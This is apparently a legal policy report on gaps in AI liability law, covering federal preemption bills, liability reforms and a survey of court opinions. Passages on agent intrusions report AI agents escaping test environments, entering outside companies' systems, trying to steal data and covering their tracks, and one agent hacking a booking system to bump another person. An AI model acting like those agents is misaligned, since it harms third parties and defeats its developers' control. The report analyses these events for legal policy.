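The last possibility is a contract claim in arbitration. With the same filing fee and chance of winning as in the $40 overcharge example, a client would gain $220 on average (0.7 × $400 − 0.3 × $200) before paying for an expert. But she would have to show that the model was faulty, and an expert might charge $5,000. If one client in 1,000 filed and all of them won, the firm would pay $80,000, or 0.1% of the total loss. In a mass arbitration, a law firm could share one expert among thousands of clients, which is probably the clients' best chance of recovering money themselves.

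The SEC could also bring a case, as it did over Schwab's robo-adviser, and might recover much of the money, but the clients could not make it bring one.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the software had recommended insulin doses instead of investments and an error had put a client in the hospital, securities law and the economic-loss rule would not apply to the bodily injury claim. The client might still have to arbitrate, but a $300,000 claim can pay for a lawyer and an expert. If the FDA had fully approved the software, preemption could bar the claim.

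Suppose instead that the adviser's mistaken sell orders push down the price of a small company's shares. A shareholder who has never used the service sells that day and loses $400. She has no contract with the firm, so she does not have to arbitrate. But the firm told her nothing false and promised her nothing, and negligence law ordinarily gives a stranger no claim for financial loss, so she is worse off than a client. If she had been physically injured instead, she would be in the same strong position as Angulo.

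A 16-year-old client could try to void the contract, including the arbitration clause and class waiver, because he is a minor, though an arbitrator might get to decide whether he can. If he succeeds, he also gives up his contract claim. He could probably get his $60 in fees back, but recovering the $400 would be harder.

Suppose the firm's app only displayed stock tips from an outside newsletter, and clients followed them. Section 230 would protect the firm from most claims over the tips, but not from claims that it broke its own promises. If the firm's software read the newsletter and chose the trades, the firm would find it much harder to argue that the recommendation came from someone else.

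| Who is harmed, and how | Main barriers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Client loses $400 | Economic-loss rule, SLUSA, class waiver | Very few clients recover |
| Client suffers bodily injury | Arbitration, perhaps preemption | Workable claim, possibly in private |
| Bystander loses $400 | Economic-loss rule | No claim |
| Bystander suffers bodily injury | Few | Workable claim before a jury |
| 16-year-old client loses $400 | Economic-loss rule, SLUSA | Fees back, perhaps more |
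| Client loses $400 on an outsider's tip | Section 230, class waiver | Claim mainly against the tipster |

The kind of loss matters most here, because removing the contract helps a plaintiff only if the law would compensate someone without a contract for the same loss.

### AI agents that enter other companies' systems

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered outside companies' computer systems without permission. As a bystander, such a company has not agreed to the developer's terms, and Section 230 should not matter because the complaint concerns a break-in, not published content. Its loss, however, is mostly financial, usually the cost of finding out what the agent did and repairing the damage.

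The economic-loss rule does not bar claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A victim can sue under the Act if the intrusion cost at least $5,000 in a year, but generally must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the AI agent, does the accessing under this law.

A company that wants to sue must therefore identify a responsible person and show what that person intended. This is fairly easy if a user told the agent to break in, but much harder if engineers gave an agent a task in what they thought was a sealed test environment and the agent escaped, because the engineers may have been careless without intending to access anyone's system. The act also expressly bars suits for negligent software design, so a developer whose agent escapes through poor design is unlikely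 to be liable under it.

State law helps only in part. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that Intel had no trespass claim over unwanted emails that neither damaged its computers nor slowed them down. An agent that deletes files might cause the kind of damage that was missing in *Hamidi*, but trespass also requires an intentional act. A negligence claim would depend on whether the deleted data counts as property, which courts have not settled. If the agent only reads confidential records, the company could spend $300,000 on an investigation and have no claim to recover the money. Its customers might also sue it for failing to protect their data.

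A developer may choose to pay for such damage to protect its reputation, especially if the victim is a large company or a customer. A small company that is harmed has less bargaining power and little legal leverage.

### A survey of 559 federal court opinions

Measuring how often barriers decide disputes over AI requires looking at many cases. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) searched the federal government's public database of opinions for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and kept opinions where the search term appeared in the first ten pages. This produced 727 opinions, from which they removed 168 in which AI was not central. They developed categories by reading samples, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. On 50 opinions that people also sorted, the agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

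Of the 559 remaining opinions, 217 concerned the use of AI in the legal process itself, such as court filings written with a chatbot. Another 135 concerned intellectual property. Only 38 (7 percent) fell under "harmful conduct", the category closest to ordinary injury law, or 11 percent if the opinions about the legal process are excluded. Even some of those 38 were business disputes, including one in which a company said that another had used its AI service without paying. Another of the 38 concerned sexual assaults on Uber passengers. The plaintiffs said the company's model had flagged a ride as high-risk but Uber had neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger.

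Yu and colleagues conclude that standing, arbitration and similar obstacles often ended claims before a court considered the harm. Their examples support this. In one, Section 230 barred a suit against Facebook over terrorist content. But they do not report how many of the 559 opinions they surveyed ended claims this way, so the survey can't show how common each barrier is.

The researchers also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 15 percent of the incidents, but only 22 opinions concerned discrimination or fairness. Another 26 percent of incidents involved AI safety failures and limitations, for which the researchers found no clear counterpart among the legal categories. They suggest that discrimination suits are rare partly because plaintiffs often have to prove intent. Constitutional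 claims do require such proof, but federal employment law also covers practices with a discriminatory effect. A job applicant has used that rule to continue his suit against Workday, which makes hiring software.

Some of the mismatch has little to do with legal barriers. Many incidents happen abroad, have no specific victim or involve a scammer nobody can identify. Cases that settle early or go to arbitration may never produce an opinion. The survey also leaves out state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending. Its search terms would probably have missed Drozd's ruling on Cigna, because Drozd calls PxDx an algorithm throughout. The survey is therefore better evidence of what federal judges write about than of how many injured people have no claim.

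### Who is left without a workable claim

The clearest liability gap is for small financial losses spread over many people. The law recognizes some of these claims, but hardly anyone can afford to bring one alone. People who lose money because of a stranger's AI system may have no claim, however large the loss. People who suffer serious distress without a physical injury often face the same problem.

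Patients whose insurers deny them care are harder to classify. Congress deliberately limited what members of employer plans can recover, partly to keep plans affordable for employers. But it did so in 1974, when a person had to review each claim. In *Davila*, Justice Ginsburg joined the Court's opinion but urged Congress to reconsider a result that left seriously injured people with almost no remedy. Congress has not done so. On the definition used here, a patient injured by a careless denial is in a gap unless one thinks Congress considered that kind of injury and accepted it.

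People with serious physical injuries usually have a legal claim, except where a federal agency has approved the product or the injury follows from a coverage decision. They may still lose, as many chatbot plaintiffs could, but a judge, jury or arbitrator will usually have to consider what the company did.

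## 2025 to 2026: proposals to override state law or shield developers

People with serious physical injuries would be worse off if Congress displaced the state law their claims depend on. Since 2025 the White House and members of both parties in Congress have proposed overriding state rules on AI. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Some would affect only statutes written for AI, while others might also affect ordinary injury suits.

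### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, as well as generally applicable laws (those that don't single out AI) if they treated AI like other systems that do a similar job. The bill expressly covered state rules on civil liability, so a state could have enforced those only if they met one of the exceptions.

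The proposed moratorium would probably have allowed ordinary negligence suits, because software companies and truck drivers owe the same duty of reasonable care. It would probably have blocked California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, because that law applies only to AI. The moratorium offered victims no federal claim to replace any state claims they lost.

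Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The executive order and the White House framework

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at many of the same laws. A president can't displace state law just by announcing a policy, so the order worked indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order didn't change injury claims. But if the task force persuaded a court to strike down a state AI statute, victims would lose any right to sue under it.

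The order also called for draft legislation, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress. In it, the White House said states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers.

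The framework also said states should not penalize developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. This could greatly affect the estate of Suzanne Adams and the families of the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge victims, who all blame OpenAI for killings that someone else committed. Their suits could continue if Congress barred only fines, but if it also barred damages, they would lose even with proof that OpenAI had been careless. The framework can be read to allow these suits, because negligence law is generally applicable and already has rules on when one party is liable for another's crime. A bill based on the framework would need to make that clear. The framework proposed no general federal claim for people injured by AI.

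### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. It exempted generally applicable laws and laws about what happens after a model's release. In return, the draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors.

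Trahan's office said the draft would replace the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for the most advanced models. It would also displace a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would probably read the draft as displacing more state law than this. The draft defined development to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

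No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to" AI, which would cover almost any state law that mentions AI, and broader than "expressly" regulating AI, which would depend on the state law's wording. He expects judges to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated.

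Suppose a state forbids companies from offering children a chatbot that engages in sexual conversation. The law appears to regulate a service, which the draft would let states do. If a company could comply by adding a filter after release, the law would probably survive. If the only reliable method were to retrain the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development instead. Whether the law survives, along with any right to sue under it, could then depend on expert testimony about how well filters work.

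The exemption for generally applicable laws should protect most negligence and product-liability suits, but the phrase "generally applicable" is not entirely clear. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no court decisions that do much to clarify what it would mean for AI. He gives the example of a Tennessee law that legislators passed because of AI, but that forbids copying a musician's voice with any technology.

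Judge-made law could raise the same problem. If California's courts held that chatbot companies must report credible threats of violence, the families in Tumbler Ridge would have a much stronger claim, but OpenAI could then argue that a duty designed for chatbot companies is no longer generally applicable. A family that blames the way a company trained its model would also be asking a jury to judge AI development. In *Riegel*, the plaintiffs argued that negligence claims escaped preemption because the duty of care applies to everyone, not just device makers, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. The family would be in a better position than the Riegels because the device statute itself contains no exemption for general laws.

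### The narrower FRONTIER Act

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labor and civil-society groups opposed the draft. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on the use and deployment of AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, welcomed the narrower preemption.

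This bill would probably not block ordinary injury suits against developers. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not need approval before releasing a model. Monsanto won because federal law required it to use the approved label, so a developer could not easily make a similar argument about its model's design.

Neither version would let an injured person sue a developer for breaking the new federal rules. The federal government and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A victim might still cite a violation as evidence of carelessness in a negligence suit under state law. The FRONTIER Act would make this easier by requiring developers to publish redacted audit reports.

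### Immunity for auditors

Both versions would protect auditors. Under *The Great American AI Act* (2026), as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published it, the only claim anyone could bring against a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed would be a federal willful-misconduct claim for death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil cases, and an auditor that had followed the rules could not be liable. People who lost only property or money could not sue the auditor.

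The definition of willful misconduct comes from the federal law that protects makers of Covid-19 vaccines. The June draft still had a reference to a "covered countermeasure", that law's term for a vaccine or similar product. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also from Trahan's office, removed the reference but kept the immunity.

There is a reasonable case for protecting auditors from some liability. An auditor that earns $5 million for an assessment might refuse the work if one mistake could cost it $2 billion, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. But developers would choose and pay their auditors, so auditors could win business by being lenient. Illinois's new audit law has this weakness, and Bullock points out that the main deterrent to developers hiring lenient auditors is the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit. The federal bills would largely remove that deterrent and rely on government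 licensing instead. Capping an auditor's liability, perhaps at ten times its fee, would preserve some of the threat without making the work uninsurable.

### The Senate draft

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. According to a summary of that report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published a text.

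Although "duty of care" is a negligence term, victims could sue only if Congress gave them a private right of action, and the report does not mention one. Because the government could block releases, a developer might also argue that letting a model go on sale after testing it amounted to federal approval. That argument would be strong if officials had examined the risk that later caused the injury and controlled later changes to the model. It would be weak if, for example, the plaintiff's son had died by suicide and officials had only checked whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

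| Proposal | State law displaced | Ordinary injury suits | New federal claim for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Probably kept | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Kept | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Burdensome AI laws and rules on development | Uncertain where a third party broke the law | No general claim |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating development | Probably kept, except against auditors | Only against auditors, for willful misconduct |
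| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties in three areas of safety regulation | Kept, except against auditors | Only against auditors, for willful misconduct |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws, extent unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### How an override could create a new gap

Suppose Congress created a duty of care for developers, let only the government enforce it, and barred states from imposing any "requirement" on how developers train and test models. Courts often read "requirement" to include damages awards. A developer then skips a safety test, and someone uses its model to contaminate a town's water. Sixty people suffer injuries costing $1.5 million each, or $90 million in total.

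If the government sues and proves a 90-day violation, the developer pays $90 million, at $1 million a day. That should deter carelessness about as well as $90 million in damages would, but the money goes to the Treasury and the 60 people receive nothing. If the government decides not to sue, the developer pays nothing.

Congress could avoid this by letting victims sue under the federal duty, directing that they receive the penalties, or preserving state claims by name. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, took the last approach in a model statute that would override many state AI rules but preserve generally applicable law, "including common law". That wording would remove much of the doubt about negligence suits. After *Geier*, however, a careful drafter would add that Congress does not intend the new federal rules to displace injury claims by implication.

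### Safe harbors for developers

A safe harbor can stop an injury suit without displacing a whole field of state law. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would create one for developers of AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. A developer would be immune from suits over the tool's errors if it published technical information about the model, told professionals about its known limits and failures, and kept that information up to date. Developers could still be sued for recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill.

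Its premise is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can catch its mistakes and is liable for failing to do so. That works if an AI system invents a legal precedent, because the lawyer can look it up, but less well if the system misses a tumor that no reasonable radiologist would have seen. The radiologist would not have been careless, and the developer would be immune even if it had trained the system carelessly, so the patient could recover from neither.

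California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models and let developers use that certification as a defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Its value to the public would have depended on how strict the certifiers were, and they would have been competing for developers' business. A milder version could treat certification as evidence of reasonable care that a plaintiff may rebut, as Texas does for products that meet federal safety standards.

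Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois legislators instead passed SB 315, the audit law.

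Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded a developer whose carelessness seriously injured 100 people, though one that injured 99 could still have been liable. Supporters of such a limit can argue that no company could pay for a catastrophe and that insurers will not cover an unlimited risk. Congress accepted a similar argument for nuclear power, but the Price-Anderson Act also set up about $16 billion of coverage for victims. SB 3444 offered victims no fund. It would also have weakened developers' incentive to prevent disasters. Suppose a $20 million test would halve a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion disaster. The test would prevent $25 million of expected harm, so negligence law would encourage the developer to run it. A developer with immunity would have no liability to avoid by running it, unless skipping it would count as reckless.

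### The case for one national standard

Supporters of an override often first cite the number of states. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China overtake the United States. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for people in other states, who never voted for its legislators.

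Supporters also worry about small firms. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that large companies can absorb the cost of audits, lawyers and insurance under laws like Colorado's, but start-ups generally can't, which could leave the industry with fewer competitors.

Opponents reply that the main state safety laws hardly conflict. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the California, New York and Illinois laws for advanced models have much the same structure. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while the other two states give them 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours can satisfy all three. Most of these duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they put little burden on start-ups. The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on hiring software, chatbots and automated decisions,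 which differ more and affect smaller companies.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The risk is that the federal limits on state laws would stay the same while models improve. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, and Bullock's main objection to the draft was that it would block laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The draft's main federal safety duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

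Public opinion may favor the draft's opponents. A Tech Oversight Project survey found that 56 percent of people in Obernolte's district and 63 percent in Trahan's opposed weakening their states' laws on catastrophic AI risk, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. However, the group campaigns against the draft, and its survey question used the loaded word "weaken."

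The best argument for federal legislation is that officials lack the statutory powers to deal with some AI risks, rather than that state laws differ. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise because no statute dealt with such a risk. Congress could give them proper powers, and give the company a right of appeal, without displacing any state's injury law.

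Some opponents of AI-specific rules say ordinary law already deals with most AI harms. The Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* argues that American common law adapts well to new technology because it focuses on particular harms, whatever caused them. This is a good reason to preserve injury suits in any override of state law, but a weaker reason to do without AI statutes, because someone who has lost $40 or suffered severe distress often has no workable common-law claim.

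### After the November 2026 elections

In September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass major AI legislation before the elections. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). A broad override of state law now looks less likely, because the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

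Democrats cannot easily pass the opposite kind of law either. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) notes that many members of the new Congress want strict AI rules but that President Trump, who prefers light regulation, could veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono hopes this will produce a modest compromise. One possibility is a bill that combines a national safety standard with clear protection for injury suits, which the FRONTIER Act already comes close to doing.

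The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and Obernolte and Trahan will have to introduce it again.

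## 2024 to 2026: reforms meant to restore claims

Democrats also plan to take up AI liability, along with independent testing and consumer safeguards, when they take control of Congress in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The Trump administration says it too prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether existing law already makes them liable. Most of the proposed reforms remove one barrier and leave others, so it matters who could sue after each one and which products companies might withdraw because of it.

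### Taking generative AI out of Section 230

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to deny online services Section 230 protection from claims about their use or supply of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote that December, and Ted Cruz objected. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators, Arnold (2023) also urged Congress to say that Section 230 does not cover generative AI.

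This reform would help a fairly small group, because courts already seem unlikely to grant immunity for most of what a model writes. The group includes people defamed when a model accurately summarizes a false web page, and people whose photographs a model turns into sexual images at a user's request. They would still have to prove fault, and the developer could still raise a First Amendment defense.

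The risk depends on the wording. A developer that could be liable for accurately summarizing a false article might stop summarizing news about anyone accused of a crime, the kind of overcaution that worried the court in *Zeran*. A forum that uses generative AI to moderate posts might also lose protection for the posts themselves. Congress could avoid both problems by excluding only the harmful content that the model adds, though that would do little more than settle the question.

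### The AI LEAD Act

The broadest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, classes and attorneys general sue in federal court. A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

1. It designed the system carelessly. The plaintiff would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.
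2. It carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
3. It made a specific promise about the system that turned out to be false.
4. It distributed the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if it took all possible care.

Much of this is ordinary product law. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses. The bill's definition of harm is more unusual because it includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. A plaintiff suing under the bill would not face the economic-loss rule or the usual limits on claims for distress.

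The bill would also make unenforceable any contract term that waives a right, rules out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability for harm the bill covers. That would probably include OpenAI's class-action waiver and its $100 liability cap.

A company's arbitration clause might survive the AI LEAD Act, because the bill never mentions the Federal Arbitration Act. In *CompuCredit Corp. v. Greenwood* (2012), customers relied on a federal statute that referred to their "right to sue" credit-repair companies and voided any waiver of their rights. The Supreme Court sent them to arbitration because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. The AI LEAD Act is clearer than that statute because it mentions forums, but a sentence naming the Federal Arbitration Act would remove the doubt. The bill doesn't mention Section 230 either.

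Because the new claim would be federal, it would also avoid SLUSA and the preemption clauses in the Medicare Act and ERISA. The 200,000 clients who each lost $400 to a faulty risk model could sue together. Patients might benefit too, since an insurer that owns its algorithm would count as a developer. Insurers would argue that Congress meant ERISA's remedies to be exclusive.

The bill's breadth makes over-deterrence a serious concern. It defines an AI system as software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which probably includes a mortgage calculator. Suppose a free calculator contains an error that no reasonable test would have caught, and 50,000 people each overpay by $300 as a result. Its developer could owe $15 million unless a court decided that a calculator cannot be "unreasonably dangerous". Plaintiffs would have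 good reason to claim strict liability, because the bill does not expressly require an alternative design for such claims.

It would also apply to new suits over harm that predates it. That would compensate more victims, but companies can no longer prevent that harm by redesigning their products, and they could not have bought insurance against a law that did not exist.

Deployers would face much less liability. They would be liable for harm only if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, or if the developer could not pay or be sued. This protects small businesses that license a model. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with such businesses. Arnold had warned that powerful developers could otherwise shift the cost to companies with less money and less control over the model.

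### Exceptions for class actions

A bill called the FAIR Act would void arbitration clauses and class waivers that customers and workers accept before a dispute arises. The House passed it in 2019 and 2022, but the Senate never voted on it.

Removing class waivers would do more than any AI-specific bill for people who lose small amounts. If an AI service overcharges a million customers by $40 each, they already have valid claims, and the class waiver is the main reason those claims are worthless. Removing the waiver would not make any new conduct unlawful, so a company that bills correctly would have little to fear from valid claims. It would still face some weak claims, and might settle them because defending against them would cost more.

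Congress could reduce that pressure by voiding class waivers only for individual claims below a threshold such as $1,000. Larger claims could stay in arbitration. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's short-lived 2017 rule also still allowed individual arbitration.

SLUSA can also block class actions by clients of automated advisers. Congress could exempt class actions alleging that an automated adviser was careless or disloyal, even if the complaint also mentions misleading statements. Under that exemption, Schwab's clients could have argued that the program kept too much of their money in cash. The exemption would not help clients who had accepted a class waiver. It would also need a narrow definition of automated advice, because software is involved in almost every trade and lawyers could otherwise relabel ordinary securities-fraud suits as automated-advice cases.

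### Agents that break into computers

Hawley's third proposal concerns intrusions by AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report published in Taiwan, describes an intrusion in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, tried to steal data from the AI company Hugging Face and covered their tracks. The intent requirement in the federal hacking law makes a case over such an intrusion hard to bring.

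On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend that law. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), published as the bill came out, reports instead that developers would be liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove.

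Under the easier standard, a company whose systems an agent had entered could recover its investigation costs by showing that the developer built its test environment carelessly, without having to show that any engineer meant to break in. Victims with small losses would gain little. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If that happened in the United States, the booking company might have a claim, but nobody would sue over one missed class.

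The bill's civil provisions are close to ordinary negligence, so the risk that they would deter useful work seems modest. The criminal provisions are more worrying because any good coding model can be used for hacking, so a developer's guilt could depend entirely on whether its precautions were reasonable. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That threat might stop companies from publishing model weights, since they cannot monitor or recall a model that anyone can download.

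### Liability without proof of carelessness

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released on October 7, 2026, goes further. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make suing easier for third parties. How much it would help them depends on which losses it covers. If it covered only injury and property damage, a company that spent $300,000 investigating a break-in would still have no claim under it.

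Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". One reason is that an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was a tort. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an AI agent's conduct can be tortious only if the agent violated a legal duty, and that AI agents have no legal duties under current law.

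According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers of certain models liable to injured non-users if a human who did what the model did would have been negligent or acted intentionally. Courts would also have presumed that the AI had whatever state of mind the tort requires, unless the developer proved otherwise.

This rule would suit the AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, because a human who did the same would be liable for fraud even though the loss is purely financial. But the developer of an automated trader would owe strangers nothing for a mistake that pushes down a share price, because a human trader who made the same honest mistake would owe them nothing. Arnold had suggested another limited form of strict liability, for models that copy themselves out of their developer's control, alter themselves or pursue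 goals of their own.

Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court has yet thought of, and it spares victims from reconstructing a company's safety work. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended it to senators but also told them the common law is flexible enough to handle many AI cases. Under strict liability, however, developers pay even for failures they could not have prevented, which might make useful agents too expensive to offer.

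### When jurors blame the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is a much smaller reform that bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The law creates no new claim, and courts might well have rejected the autonomy defense anyway. For the same reasons, it is unlikely to deter any useful product.

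AB 316 doesn't control where a jury puts blame that it might otherwise have placed on the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where people move that blame, using 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant read two of four invented cases, which included a kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's files. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again.

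Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI in at least one. How often that blame shifted to the victim or user depends on the comparison. In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or user took on some of the AI's share, rather than the company taking on all of it. This is partly arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to add up to 100 percent. In 27 percent of those answers, the victim or user received more than they would have if everyone's share had grown in proportion.

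One participant first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The table shows what the victim would collect after losing $100,000 if the user had no money.

| Second division of fault | Several-only liability | Joint and several liability |
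|---|---:|---:|
| Company takes the AI's whole share | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Participant's actual answer | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for toxic spills. The remedy would not restore the $15,000 that this victim loses because the participant shifted blame to him. It could also be harsh, because a company only 1 percent at fault might owe almost the whole award if the main wrongdoer cannot pay. Requiring a minimum share of fault, as Texas does, would prevent that but leave some victims without full compensation.

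The researchers also tested whether people would invent fault to help a victim get paid. After learning a rule under which a small change in fault would greatly change the payout, participants moved their assessment of fault across the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers. That is mildly reassuring, but they heard no arguments from lawyers and did not deliberate with other jurors.

Another reason for caution is that a real verdict form would not list the AI, so jurors might never form a separate view of its share. The researchers also wrote two of the four cases so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. Moving the AI's share to the user may have been right in those cases, although participants blamed the AI less often in them.

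Colorado has taken the opposite approach for discrimination suits over important automated decisions. Its 2026 law assigns developers and deployers each their own share of the fault, Nguyen and colleagues report. If courts divide damages the same way, an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool could not collect a bankrupt developer's share from the employer. The AI LEAD Act is confusing on this point because it calls developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of harm that each one caused, which sounds like several-only liability.

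### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for the 27 member states to put it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there cannot sue a company directly under the directive, because directives bind governments rather than private parties.

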